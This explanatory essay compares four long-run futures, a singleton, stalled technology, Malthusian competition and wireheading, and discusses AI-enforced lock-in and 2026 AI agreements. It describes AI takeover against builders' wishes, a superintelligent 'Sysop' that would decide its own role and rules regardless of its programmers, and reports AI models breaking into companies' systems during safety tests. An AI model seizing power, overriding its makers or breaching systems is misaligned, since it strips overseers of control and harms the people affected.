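# Four scenarios for the long-run future: a singleton, stalled technology, Malthusian competition and wireheading

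## The four scenarios and where the comparison comes from

Philosophers, economists and futurists have long asked what condition human civilisation might settle into if it survives for thousands or millions of years. Four answers are common. One power could come to control the world, technology could stop advancing, competition could push incomes down to the minimum needed to sustain the population, or people could give themselves over to artificially produced pleasure.

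A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy. For example, countries might keep their flags and parliaments, while a council that nobody could overthrow had the power to stop any of them from raising an army, building a forbidden weapon or founding a colony outside its law. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) points out in *The Future of Human Evolution* that a singleton can be a world government but doesn't have to be. It could also be a dictator, a tight alliance or a machine. If AI systems monitor, interpret or enforce the rules, it is an AI-supervised singleton, regardless of who chose the rules.

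Stalled technology means a lasting end, or near end, to the growth of technological capability, whatever the cause. In such a world, a woman might repair the same model of engine as her grandmother did, take the same medicines, and find nothing out of date in a nine-hundred-year-old manual. Growth might stop because researchers have attained nearly every important capability that physics allows, a state called technological maturity. It might also stop because further discoveries cost more than anyone will pay, or because a government has outlawed research. The stall could come at a medieval level of technology or far above the present one.

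The Malthusian condition is named after the political economist Thomas Robert Malthus (1766–1834), who argued that higher wages lead workers to raise more surviving children, whose numbers then drive wages back down. If a better crop doubles a valley's harvest, for example, everyone eats well for a generation and more children live. Some generations later, the valley holds twice as many people, each eating only as much as their ancestors did before the new crop. Population in this condition grows until typical income is only just enough to sustain it. The income at which a population just replaces itself is called subsistence, which need not mean hunger or misery. In some far-future versions, the population consists of software minds in a data centre that earn just enough to pay for the computing power they run on.

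Wireheading is producing pleasure or satisfaction by acting directly on the brain or mind, without the activities that normally cause it. For example, an implant might give its owner the satisfaction other people get from finishing a piece of work or seeing an old friend. Wireheading counts as a long-run scenario only if it involves most of a society, not just a few addicts.

Each scenario concerns a different feature of the future. A singleton is about who decides, stalled technology about whether capability still grows, the Malthusian condition about what limits population, and wireheading about what people pursue. They could therefore occur together. A world government might forbid research, let births run until everyone lives at subsistence, and hand out implants to keep the peace. The definitions allow this combination, though the causes might not, since a government strong enough to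 forbid research could presumably limit births too. Because the scenarios can overlap, their probabilities need not sum to 100 per cent. A forecaster could consistently give a singleton 50 per cent, a technological stall 60 and a return to subsistence 40. The four scenarios also don't include every possibility. None of them describes a world of many independent states with improving technology, rising incomes and people busy with ordinary lives, which is roughly the world of the past two centuries.

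### How the comparison developed

Bostrom's 2004 paper set two of the scenarios against each other. He attacked what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution has so far produced minds, culture and better lives and can be trusted to continue. He argued from selection, the process by which variants that grow or spread even slightly faster come to make up most of a population. If 1 per cent of a population grows by 2 per cent a year while the rest grows by 1 per cent, the minority becomes the majority after about 470 years. The arithmetic does not depend on genes, so the variants can be families, religions, firms or computer programs.

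Programs matter because of uploads. An upload, or whole brain emulation, is a working software copy of a particular human mind. To make one, technicians would slice and scan a preserved brain, reconstruct its network of neurons from the images, and run a model of that network on a powerful computer. Nobody can do this yet. An upload could reproduce almost instantly, and each copy would start with all the skills of the original, so Bostrom put the possible doubling time of an upload population at days or less. No economy grows that fast, and average income would drop towards subsistence. (AGI, meaning AI able to do almost any human task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, raises many of the same issues without copying anybody in particular.)

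Bostrom suggested that the winners in such a population might be those who gave up play, friendship and perhaps even consciousness to work more efficiently. He saw no strong reason to believe or disbelieve this, but that uncertainty was enough to cast doubt on the Panglossian view. If competition does lead there by default, he argued, only a singleton could steer evolution elsewhere, because a lesser power that sacrificed productivity to protect other values would lose ground to powers that did not. This first version of the comparison therefore presents a singleton as the way to avoid the Malthusian future.

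Bostrom (2009) took a broader approach in *The Future of Humanity*, which he had circulated in draft in 2007, and sorted the long-run possibilities into four families. The first is extinction. In the second, recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls and rebuilds. In the third, plateau, technology levels off near the present level or somewhat above it, before it has fundamentally altered the human condition. The fourth, posthumanity, is broad enough to include both very good and very bad futures. Bostrom admits that his threshold for it is crude. Any one of several changes is enough, including a population above a trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years, near-complete control by most people over what they see, hear and feel, or psychological suffering becoming rare.

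The economist Robin Hanson touched on all four scenarios in *This is the Dream Time*, a short essay he published on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in 2009. He forecast a Malthusian future in which most of our distant descendants live near subsistence "unless strong central controls prevent it", an exception that corresponds to the singleton. He thought these poor descendants would still be basically happy. He also expected technology to nearly stall, since by then they would know almost everything worth knowing and truly important discoveries would be rare. The closest he came to wireheading was to suggest that they might explore virtual realities full of delusion, but he thought they would understand that these were not real, and that the delusions would not much influence history. The "dream time" is the present, a brief period of fast growth in which people are rich enough to act on false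 beliefs and on values that do nothing for their survival or reproduction.

The essay grew out of an argument between Hanson and the economist Bryan Caplan. In a 2009 post on Econlib, Caplan had asked why growth could not go on forever inside simulations, where everyone might rule a private utopia. Hanson replied on 22 September 2009, in *Limits to growth*, that the galaxy holds only about 10^70 atoms. For the economy to grow by a factor of 10^200, each atom would on average have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living. Caplan responded in *Robin's Atoms* (2009) by imagining a universe that contains one person and a virtual reality machine in which whatever he thinks happens. If that person finds the virtual world a good substitute for the real one, Caplan asked, why not call his standard of living infinitely higher than ours?

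Caplan's question shifted the discussion from what an economy can produce to what a person can be made to experience, and counting atoms alone seems unlikely to answer it. But the question doesn't refute the Malthusian forecast, because the simulated god still needs hardware, which somebody else may want to use to run more people. Two days later, again on Econlib, Caplan accepted Hanson's forecast for flesh-and-blood lives but argued that people at "subsistence" could still enjoy wonderful entertainment and art.

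Unenumerated's *Staving Off Cosmic Malthus* (2009) suggested that culture might keep evolving faster than genes and so keep overriding them. *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a forum post, collected possible escapes from subsistence and put a singleton first. In the comments, one reader proposed something like wireheading, with activities so enjoyable that most people would stop having children. Another replied that selection would favor the rest, who would keep multiplying until they hit the limit anyway.

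Ten years later, *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, including Hanson, 2019) tried to turn such discussion into a field of study. It distinguishes four classes of trajectory. In status quo trajectories, civilisation stays broadly recognisable. In catastrophe trajectories, it suffers great harm, up to and including extinction. In technological transformation trajectories, AI, uploads, biotechnology or atomically precise manufacturing puts it on a fundamentally different course. In astronomical trajectories, it expands beyond Earth. The paper acknowledges that the classes overlap, since a breakthrough could cause a catastrophe or make expansion into space possible. It also acknowledges that the boundary of the "status quo" is fuzzy, since present trends, continued for long enough, lead to a world very different from today's.

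Neither typology was built to house the four scenarios, and the fit is loose:

| Scenario | Among the families of Bostrom (2009) | Among the classes of Baum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton | Plateau, if it preserves the present order; otherwise posthumanity | No class of its own; possible in several |
| Stalled technology | Plateau, if the stall comes early; posthumanity, if it comes at maturity | Status quo, if early; catastrophe, if survivors never rebuild industry; transformation that levels off, if late |
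| Malthusian condition | Posthumanity, if uploads bring it about; plateau, if ordinary births do | Transformation, with uploads; astronomical, once settlers have filled the room available |
| Wireheading | Most naturally posthumanity, through control of experience | Transformation |

The comparison is loose because both typologies plot a single quantity against time. Bostrom plots the level of technological development, and Baum and colleagues plot an unspecified measure of the size of civilisation. Such a graph does not show who holds power or what people want, so a singleton is compatible with almost any curve.

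Both typologies include extinction, but the four scenarios do not. The comparison leaves it out because it would rule out all four alike, so its probability does not help anyone choose among them, even if that probability is high. Bostrom cites the philosopher John Leslie, who put the chance that humanity fails to survive the next five centuries at 30 per cent, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave humanity no better than even odds of surviving the twenty-first century. Extinction here means dying out with no successor. If uploads or engineered species take over from *Homo sapiens*, they can still live under a singleton or at subsistence, and Baum and colleagues likewise count any civilisation that traces back to the current human population as "human".

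### Reaching a state and staying in it

To argue for any of the four scenarios, one must show both that the world would reach it and that the world would stay there. The evidence for these two claims can be quite unrelated. For example, a war might explain how a singleton came to exist without showing whether the victor's heirs could maintain it.

The second part is harder over these stretches of time. An arrangement with a 1 per cent chance of breaking down each century has a 37 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand years and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a hundred thousand. For even odds of lasting a million years, the risk per century has to average about one in 14,000. A lasting state therefore needs some mechanism that keeps the risk tiny or shrinks it over time.

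Bostrom applied this kind of test to his own families of scenarios. Recurrent collapse is unlikely to last, because each cycle brings some chance that civilisation becomes posthuman or goes extinct. Unless that chance falls towards zero quickly enough, the cycle is certain to end eventually. A plateau is somewhat more likely to last, because a very stable political system with greatly increased powers of surveillance might maintain it. That system looks much like a singleton, so the durability of one scenario may depend on another. A posthuman civilisation could in principle slide back, though Bostrom thought the yearly chance of this might decline once it had spread through space.

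If the four scenarios lasted, they would also do so for different reasons. The Malthusian condition restores itself: when a plague thins the population, incomes rise, more children survive, and the growing population pushes incomes back down. A singleton doesn't restore itself this way, so it has to keep defeating challengers. A technological stall would last without effort if nothing remained to discover, but one that rests on a ban would need constant policing. Wireheads may have no wish to stop, but people who declined the implant might interfere with them.

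### How far ahead anyone can see

Uncertainty does not always grow with distance, so it can make sense to discuss the world a million years from now even though forecasters struggle with next year. Bostrom gives the example of a traveller. Nobody may be able to tell where she will be an hour after setting out, yet it can be quite predictable that she will have arrived five hours later. Some constraints, such as the speed of light or a small but persistent difference in growth rates, matter only in the long run. Prediction also comes in degrees, and ruling something out counts. Baum and colleagues can say with some confidence that the status quo will not last indefinitely, because the ageing Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in a few hundred million to a few billion years. They can say this without knowing what will replace the status quo.

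The example works, however, because the traveller has a destination and nothing diverts her. The parties to this debate disagree about whether history has a destination. Hanson forecasts that it does, and that selection will eventually bring civilisation to subsistence by whatever route it takes. A singleton would be more like a fork in the road. Its founding could be a lock-in, an event after which some feature of the long-run future is much less uncertain than before, and how that feature turned out might depend on who was ahead in a particular decade. In that case the far future would be at least as hard to predict as the medium term.

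A good record so far also doesn't show that the future will be pleasant. Bostrom notes that observers can only find themselves on a planet where evolution got as far as producing observers, so they would look back on a history of success even if nearly every other planet had failed. We could know the final outcome and still not know what the transition to it would be like. In an Overcoming Bias post for the fifteenth anniversary of his essay, Hanson conceded that he had not reflected much on how hard and painful the return to adaptive behaviour might be.

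## What a singleton is and whether one would form

Bostrom took the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with only one member. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the agency at the top of a singleton can fend off threats to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A government of all Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were close enough to challenge it. Two singletons could exist in parts of the universe too distant ever to affect each other.

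The definition doesn't specify who holds these powers or what they do with them. A democratic world republic qualifies if no province could break away by force and no general could overthrow it. Its citizens could vote on its goals and otherwise pursue many unrelated projects, as people in liberal democracies do now. A world dictatorship qualifies under the same conditions, which rule out a dictator facing an undefeated rebel army. A superintelligent machine qualifies if nobody else could endanger it or thwart its plans. People might hardly notice such a machine if, like one Bostrom imagines, it only guaranteed security in the background and otherwise left everyone alone.

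Self-enforcing norms could also form a singleton. Suppose a moral code tells its followers to favour one another in trade, hiring and defence. Once enough people follow the code and can detect cheats, everyone else does better by joining, and the code spreads across the world without a ruler. Bostrom counts this as a singleton if the code is detailed enough to make world society pursue goals in a coordinated way. He also counts a world in which all advanced cultures hold the same values. Few people would call either a decision-making agency, and he grants that he uses "agency" broadly. Today's global norms are far too limited to form a singleton. Governments almost everywhere respect the immunity of foreign diplomats because they want their own diplomats to be safe, but that norm doesn't determine who may raise taxes or armies.

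The United Nations lacks both powers. It has no army of its own, it depends on its members' contributions, and any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto action against itself. Bostrom classes the UN and the League of Nations as attempts at a limited form of world government. A lone superpower isn't a singleton either, as long as others can defy it. No country could match the United States in the 1990s, yet India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and North Korea did so in 2006. The United States was a hegemon, a country that gets its way more often than any other. To become a singleton, it would have needed the power to stop any challenger from rising.

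The United States was once a borderline case. Under the Articles of Confederation, in force from 1781 to 1789, Congress handled war and diplomacy for all thirteen states but could not levy taxes, and had to ask the states for money and soldiers. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi of the Center for the Governance of AI is unsure whether this was one state or many under the sociologist Max Weber's definition of a state, which requires a monopoly on legitimate force. A world confederation organized the same way would fail Bostrom's test, because it could not tax and might not be able to put down a large rebellious member. But small amendments could turn it into a singleton, and it might be hard to say in which year that happened.

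A singleton need not be totalitarian. Totalitarianism is a matter of how much a government controls its subjects' lives, and Stalin's government controlled them closely without being a singleton, because it had powerful foreign rivals. An AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power against the wishes of the people who built them, need not produce a singleton either. It would if one system prevailed, but if several hostile systems divided the world between them, humans would have lost control without a singleton forming.

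### The case for the singleton hypothesis

The singleton hypothesis is the claim that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom calls it an open question but thinks it more likely than not. The word "eventually" makes this easier to defend, since a singleton that formed fifty thousand years from now would still count. The broad definition also helps. Someone could give a world government only a 20 per cent chance, an all-powerful AI 20 per cent and a worldwide convergence of values 15 per cent, and still agree with Bostrom if these outcomes were mutually exclusive, because the total would be 55 per cent.

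Assadi's argument starts from the growth of political units. People lived in bands of hunter-gatherers, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and more recently they have added regional alliances and global institutions. If the trend continues, it ends with a single unit. He mentions a parallel in biology, where single cells came first, then sponges, then animals with specialised organs, then ant colonies and wolf packs.

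Assadi objects that no state has ever ruled the whole world, and that all of recorded politics took place among competitors. We would also see a trend towards larger units if the world were heading for three or four permanent blocs. The trend has not been steady either. The United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 193 now, largely because the European empires broke up. The last step, to a single world power, could also differ from the earlier ones, in which competition with rivals often favoured larger units. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers, for example, because farmland fed more people and the larger groups tended to win fights over territory. Such rivalry might lead one bloc to conquer the last of the others, but it would give them no reason to merge peacefully, since they would have no outsider to unite against.

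The historical record doesn't settle the matter because, as Assadi points out, for most of history nobody had the technology to run a world government. A Roman emperor could not have governed China when an order took many months to arrive, so we can infer little from his failure about an age in which orders cross the planet in a fraction of a second.

Much of the argument therefore depends on technology. Bostrom expects a singleton to become easier to create with better surveillance, reliable lie detection, faster communication, AI and perhaps even mind control. Lie detection might let a ruler screen officials for disloyalty, or let two governments negotiating a union check each other's sincerity. Cryptography could have the opposite effect. If people move more of their lives and business online and encrypt it, a central authority can't see what it is supposed to control. Bostrom confines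 this point to singletons that rely on strong central control, though a self-enforcing moral code would surely also suffer if cheats could hide. We can't tell from his list of technologies whether they will help authorities watch people more than they help people hide.

The remaining premise is that people would have good reasons to want a singleton. Independent powers may each arm because the others do, even if all would rather disarm. Bostrom says there could also be a race to colonise space, in which competitors use up resources that a coordinated civilisation would have saved. He also worries that one group might get a decisive technological lead and use it against everybody else. If such problems become more pressing, and only a singleton can solve them, he expects support for one to grow. A disaster could speed this up, just as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the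 United Nations.

However, people often fail to reach arrangements that would benefit them all. States can't trust each other's promises to disarm because no common authority enforces them, and the same distrust would make it hard to set up that authority. A singleton may also not be the only solution. Assadi describes the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, whom the political scientist Elinor Ostrom made famous. In the 1970s they limited the number of licences, divided the fishing grounds into numbered spots, drew lots for them, and moved along by one spot each day so that everyone got a turn at the best places. They enforced the system themselves. Governments also agreed globally to restrict CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, without forming a world state.

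These cases were easier than disarmament, though, because a fisher who finds a neighbour in his spot loses only a day's catch, while a state that learns too late that its neighbour has kept its bombs may lose everything. The premise is therefore strongest for the most dangerous technologies, where a single undetected cheat could be decisive. Even there, as Bostrom allows, people might judge a singleton the greater danger and resist it. He gives no numbers for his premises, so his "more likely than not" is a personal judgement rather than a calculation.

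### Union by consent and by conquest

States might form a world government voluntarily, by giving up power a little at a time. Assadi notes that countries have grown more alike since the end of the Cold War through official institutions, activist networks and informal policy discussions. For example, very different countries have adopted similar rules on human cloning. He cites Hanson's suggestion that national elites are merging into one global elite, which might over time turn into a kind of world government. In such a world, a health minister who broke with the international consensus would lose the respect of her peers abroad, and that threat might be enough to make her conform.

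International institutions can threaten little more than a loss of respect, which won't stop someone who badly wants a nuclear bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps countries develop civilian nuclear power, and withholds this help from those it finds to be seeking nuclear weapons. That may sway a government that wants reactors more than weapons. Assadi argues that if such institutions could enforce their decisions directly, they would have become a world government. He also finds it much easier to imagine nearly all countries joining one voluntarily than all of them doing so, so even a mostly peaceful union might end with some coercion of the holdouts.

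The push for union could also come from a movement that doesn't exist yet. In the year 600, someone asking whether one state would ever control the whole Middle East and North Africa would probably have compared the chances of the Byzantines and the Persians and missed Islam, whose armies took most of the region within about a century. Assadi warns against overlooking new religions and ideologies in the same way.

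To conquer the world, a power needs an advantage over everyone else combined, and it might get one by growing faster. By Assadi's figures, the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent, and turned it from a politically marginal country into a leading one. He suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 per cent, roughly the present share of China or the United States, to perhaps 95 per cent.

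Going from 15 to 95 per cent of world output is a much larger jump than going from 1 to 15 per cent, as Britain did. When Britain had 1 per cent, the rest of the world produced 99 times as much as it did. When it had 15 per cent, the rest produced less than six times as much, so Britain had outgrown the others by a factor of about 17. A country that started at 15 per cent and outgrew the others by the same factor would end up with about three-quarters of world output. To reach 95 per cent, it would have to outgrow them by a factor of about 108. If its economy grew by 30 per cent a year while the rest of the world grew by 3 per cent, this would take about twenty years, during which its rivals could copy its methods, form an alliance or attack first. Britain lost its lead because the United States and Germany industrialised too, and even at its height the British Empire covered only about a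 quarter of the world's land.

A country could also pull ahead because its rivals stopped growing, but that would take much longer. If the leader grew by 3 per cent a year and everyone else stood still, it would need almost 160 years to get from 15 to 95 per cent.

The share of world output a coalition would need to dominate the rest depends on weapons. Assadi thinks that a coalition with 5 per cent of world output could have a good deal of leverage over one with 95 per cent if it had nuclear weapons. He puts North Korea's economy at about a twentieth of South Korea's, yet its bombs and the artillery aimed at Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of the influence. If offence became stronger than defence, a conqueror might not need economic growth at all. A nuclear power that alone learned to block missiles might threaten every other country without fear of retaliation.

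### One leader or several

AI is the technology that people most often expect to produce such a lead, but they disagree about whether it would. *Superintelligence 17*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single agent takes over the world. The notes describe Hanson as perhaps the loudest proponent of the view that this outcome is more likely.

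In a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that several powers would advance more or less together, and that the leader would never get far enough ahead to dictate to the others. In his view, capability grows through many small innovations, and any one team gets most of them from other people. Ideas leak, employees change jobs, and companies sell what they know because that pays better than hoarding it. A project that isolated itself would have to invent more than the rest of the world combined to pull ahead. The Industrial Revolution fits this view, since British methods spread to other countries within decades.

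Yudkowsky replied that AI could break this pattern. People can learn new skills but can't redesign their own brains. An AI that was good at AI research could improve its own design, and the improved version could make further improvements faster. Much of the progress would then happen inside one project, without needing trade or outside ideas. When growth is that fast, a short head start produces a large lead in capability. A project six months ahead of the next is about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Bostrom thinks an agency with a decisive lead could use it to stop the others from catching up.

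The runner-up would still reach the leader's present level in six months, so the leader would have to act before then. It would also need time to build what it designs, since a missile shield can't stop missiles until it has been built. If the leader needs longer to turn capability into control than the runner-up needs to catch up, there will be several powers, at least for a while. Assadi leaves open whether there would be a singleton or several powers, since several countries might speed up at once or in quick succession. In the discussion under the reading-group notes, one reader argued that any superintelligence would first be used for military purposes, including stopping others from getting one. Another answered that if the capability arrived in small steps, nobody would have a large enough advantage to do this.

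Events in 2026 gave some support to each side. In June the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took them offline to comply, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). The government was withholding its country's lead even from allies, which does not fit well with the open trade in ideas that Hanson relies on. But the attempt to keep the lead also gave others a reason to catch up. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, called the decision "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI. Whether anyone gains a commanding lead may depend on whether we count companies or countries. Several American companies are close together at the frontier, but a government that can make one of them switch off its best models could perhaps take control of all of them, which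 could give that one state a commanding lead.

### The agreements of late 2026

Bostrom expects shared danger to push governments towards common institutions, and the autumn of 2026 was a small test of that idea. AI models had broken into real companies' systems during safety tests. This alarmed politicians and executives, who responded with several agreements and proposals, but none of these gave anyone the power to enforce it.

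On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI. The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, to have these controls checked by an internal team and an independent auditor, and to make a board committee responsible for fixing any problems found. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump described it as morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. A company that broke these promises would risk embarrassment and perhaps a stricter law later. No foreign government is a party to the Accord,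 so it moves no power from states to a higher body.

The talks between the United States and China bear more directly on whether a singleton could form by consent, because no world government could form that way without both countries. At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House reported that the leaders had agreed to use the term "SI", for super intelligence (AFP, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026), but the State Council kept to "AI" in the Chinese version (quoted in ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

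Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how this would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, and they still have to decide which operations count as major. Assadi calls this a commitment problem, meaning that there is currently no way to extract a binding promise from a sovereign state. An incident channel might keep an accident from turning into a war, but it gives neither government any authority over the other. The United States did use coercive power that month, but on its own behalf, when its Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent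 insists in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that the military understanding will not affect the competition between the two countries.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which Macron launched on 9 November, is more detailed. Developers promised to publish the known risks of their systems, let qualified outside experts evaluate them and set up ways of shutting them down, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer liability for large-scale harm, and both groups promised better early warning of serious incidents. Six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration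 on AI safety and security*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The French presidency's communiqué includes no timetable or sanctions, as Libnanews points out in *International security of the AI* (2026). In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, does not object to the content but predicts that it will never work without regulators to follow it up.

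At the United Nations on 22 September, 20 countries asked member states to consider an institution for AI a little like the International Atomic Energy Agency. It could set standards, enable verification and call governments together when AI reached certain capability levels. On the same day, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

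Two months later, on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He suggested that they begin with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. These resemble what companies had already promised in Washington and Paris, so there is some of the convergence among elites that a voluntary union would need. But a Secretary-General can't compel governments to act, and Guterres was about to leave office. The General Assembly had set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025, and its 40 members published a preliminary report the following July, according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. The panel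 can warn governments about a dangerous model but has no power to order anyone to switch it off.

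## How AI could keep a singleton's rules in force

Until now, rulers who wanted to make their rules permanent have had to rely on other people to enforce them. The pharaoh Akhenaten stopped the worship of every Egyptian god but Aten and tried to erase the names of the others. After he died, Egyptians gradually went back to their old religion and demolished many of his monuments. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) suggest in *AGI and Lock-in* that he might have prevented this if he could have enforced stability, and they argue that AGI would give later rulers the means to do so. An AI-supervised singleton could use software as its police, soldiers, judges and clerks. The software wouldn't age or take bribes, and it might never come to doubt the cause.

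How firmly AI would hold the rules in place depends partly on who can change them, which varies with the AI's role.

### Instrument, guardian or ruler

Suppose a council of nine people commands all the world's police robots, and AI systems read everyone's messages, flag plots and make arrests on the council's orders. These systems protect the council from everyone else, but the council can change any rule by giving a new order, and so can anyone who inherits its seats or steals its passwords.

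A guardian would instead enforce fixed rules and otherwise leave people alone. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, called such a system a "Sysop" (system operator) and imagined it as the operating system of the whole Solar System. People could do what they liked with any matter they owned, but a man who tried to turn his share into a laser aimed at your house would get an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky thought that a world of many independent superintelligences would need something like this, because sooner or later one of them would attack and overpower everybody who lacked perfect defences. If perfect defences did exist, a tyrant behind them could create and torture trillions of victims, and nobody could get in to stop it.

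In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed a more intrusive, temporary guardian. His "AI Nanny" would be somewhat smarter than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge force of robots. It would suppress technologies that threatened its mission, help abolish disease and scarcity, and hand over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure he admits is arbitrary. Its programming would strongly inhibit it from changing its own goals or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it.

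Nobody could order the Nanny to follow different rules. People could try to persuade it that it had misread its goals, and it would have instructions to listen with an open mind, but Goertzel concedes that it might misinterpret those instructions too. Yudkowsky's Sysop would behave like a guardian from day to day, but it would make the final decisions about its own rules. He says that the programmers would not decide whether to have a Sysop. A benevolent superintelligence would take on the role if it concluded that this was best. In a mailing-list post of March 2001, *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, he added that it would drop the role if it judged that the arrangement was failing.

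That makes the guardian close to an AI ruler, which sets the rules itself and is the only one who can change them. People might give an AI this power, or the AI might seize it. As long as the AI didn't change the rules, people might live under it for centuries without being able to tell whether it was a guardian or a ruler.

Goertzel's case for the Nanny depends on it being much easier to build than a superintelligence that stays benevolent while redesigning itself. But according to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems. Goertzel has a point, because the Nanny would avoid one of the hardest problems by not redesigning itself. It would still have to interpret phrases like "a strong majority" as its makers meant them, for two centuries, while it controlled the world's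 robots. Any of these jobs would require AI with dependable goals.

### Storing values and building AI to pursue them

Finnveden and colleagues are most concerned with global value lock-in, after which every powerful actor holds values from a much smaller range than was possible before, and none is likely to adopt values from outside it. The philosopher Toby Ord had defined lock-in by whether anyone can still change things. Finnveden and colleagues instead define it by a fall in uncertainty, because it is hard to say what an AI "can" do if its makers built it to dislike certain changes.

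They conclude that if AGI exists, and most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up an institution and let it defend itself, the institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The goals could be almost anything, from democracy to reverence for a particular religion, except for a few that rule out their own lock-in. They argue that this is feasible, but only briefly discuss whether anyone would do it.

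The argument begins with how to preserve the founders' views. Writing preserves too little, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of gene editing. An institution could instead store a mind, either an upload of a founder or an AI that had spent years discussing difficult cases with the founders. Later generations could start it up and ask it questions.

Stored bits get corrupted, but comparing several copies can correct the errors. Suppose a stored mind takes up ten trillion bits, and each bit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping in any year. A single copy would pick up ten billion errors in the first year. With 21 copies and a yearly check that resets each bit to the majority value, the chance of even one wrong bit after a million years is about 4 in a billion. Error-correcting codes can do this with far less duplication. The calculation assumes that errors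 strike the copies independently. A meteor that hits a data centre damages everything inside it, so the institution would spread its copies around the world, and then only a global catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy them all.

The institution would also need AI that pursues the stored values. Making AI pursue the goals its makers intend is called alignment, and nobody yet knows how to do it reliably. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment" (Bensinger 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). But Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face an easier alignment problem than companies do. It could make do with human-level AI, and it could forbid unaligned rivals, which would let it use safe methods that are far too slow for a competitive market.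 It could also tolerate small deviations. For example, an AI that enforces a weapons ban doesn't need to settle every borderline case as its creators would have, as long as it stops the flagrant violations.

They conclude that this version of the problem is probably solvable with enough time and investment. They do not show how to solve it, and everything that follows depends on a solution. They expect that if people deploy powerful AI before solving alignment, misaligned AI is more likely to end up in charge than human politics is to continue as usual.

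### Keeping the values from drifting

Value drift is unintended change over time in the goals of a person, an institution or an AI system. People's values shift as they age, give in to social pressure or hear a new argument. Error correction keeps a stored mind intact, but it can't stop a working mind's goals from changing in response to what it learns, and an AI that governs has to keep learning. If the AI's values are spread across many habits of thought, as ours seem to be, any new experience might shift them a little.

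The proposed remedy is for the institution to start a fresh copy of the original stored mind when a difficult question comes up, tell it only what it needs to know, and ask for a ruling. The philosopher William MacAskill, writing for the research organisation Forethought in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

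Someone still has to tell the fresh copy about the case, and that person or system can slant the summary. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose waking many copies, giving them the evidence in different orders, and letting them discuss it. If the verdict depends on the order, something has probably gone wrong. Copies that know less could also supervise copies that know more, and report any that began to defend something the original would never have accepted.

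If some argument reliably corrupted every copy that heard it, the institution could build weak AI systems to recognise the argument and keep it out. It could even ban philosophy to preserve values that would not survive scrutiny. Such a ban could widen the range of values an institution could preserve. If there are moral truths that any serious inquirer would eventually find, institutions that allowed free inquiry would all drift towards them, and only those that refused to inquire could keep other values.

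It may also be unclear what counts as drift. An AI might be instructed to preserve democracy in a world where a candidate can make a million uploads of himself the night before an election. If the AI doesn't let the uploads vote, it may be hard to tell whether it has departed from its instructions or applied them correctly, because the founders never considered the case. A panel of copies of the AI can produce a ruling that everyone follows, which might be enough for stability, but it can't prove that the founders would have agreed.

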